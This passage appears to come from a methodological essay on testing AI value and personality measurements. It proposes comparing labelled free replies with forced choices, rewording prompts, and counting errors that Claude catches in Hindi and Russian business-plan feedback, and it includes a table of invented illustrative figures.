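*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives two main explanations for a structure that differs between people and models: either the test is flawed, or personality works differently in models, if they have one at all. Similarly, when a structure changes between prompts or languages, the questionnaire or labeller may work differently in the new setting, or the model may really combine values differently there.

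The results on reversed statements clearly favour the explanation that the questionnaires are faulty. Agreeing with both "I enjoy meeting new people" and "I avoid parties" is not evidence that a model has an unusual kind of sociability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) also points to the finding that scores from free text largely reproduced Schwartz's circle of values, while questionnaires did not. This is weaker evidence against the questionnaires, because the model that scored the text may have introduced some of the circular structure.

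Other results suggest that context matters. Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kovač and colleagues that found context strongly affected the values ChatGPT expressed. That was an early chatbot, but Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 also shows a gap between ordinary and harmful requests. The differences between languages may be real too. Anthropic suggests that Claude has less training data in some languages, that the mix of texts differs, and that Claude may be following different conversational norms. However, all of these results concern which values a model expresses. A model could express more warmth in Hindi without any change in how warmth relates to rigor.

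Testing a single instrument in many contexts can't separate the two explanations, because either would make the results vary. The analyst needs to use two instruments that are unlikely to share errors in the same two contexts. One could be a labeller reading free replies, and the other could record which of two actions the model takes when it has to pick one, which requires no judgement about value words. For each instrument, the analyst calculates the correlations between values in each context and subtracts one table from the other. The invented figures below show how three correlations change between personal advice and business writing.

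| Pair of values | Change in labelled replies | Change in choices, if values depend on context | Change in choices, if the labeller is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| warmth, rigor | +0.40 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| warmth, honesty | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| caution, efficiency | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

If both instruments show the same changes, the values combine differently in the two contexts. If only one shows them, that instrument is probably flawed, or the two measure different things. With a full list of values, the analyst can correlate the changes from the two instruments, then shuffle the value names to estimate how much agreement would arise by chance.

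Repeating the measurement with new prompts of the same kind is also necessary. If two samples of personal advice differ as much as advice differs from business writing, the model may have no stable structure in either context, or the samples may be too small to show it. Rewording the prompts without changing the request is a further check. Values that depend on context should change with the situation but hardly at all with the phrasing. If new phrasing alters the loadings as much as a new situation does, the measurement is probably faulty.

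To test the language shifts, researchers could plant ten errors in each of many business plans and ask Claude for feedback on each plan many times in Hindi and in Russian. The number of errors Claude points out in each reply would measure rigor without depending on a labeller's sense of politeness. If Claude caught fewer errors in Hindi, the shift towards warmth would involve a real loss of rigor. Readers who don't know the error counts could also rate the warmth of each reply. If Claude caught fewer errors in its warmer replies in both languages, Warmth vs. Rigor would describe the same trade-off in each. If this happened only in Russian, a Hindi score on that axis would mean something different from a Russian one.
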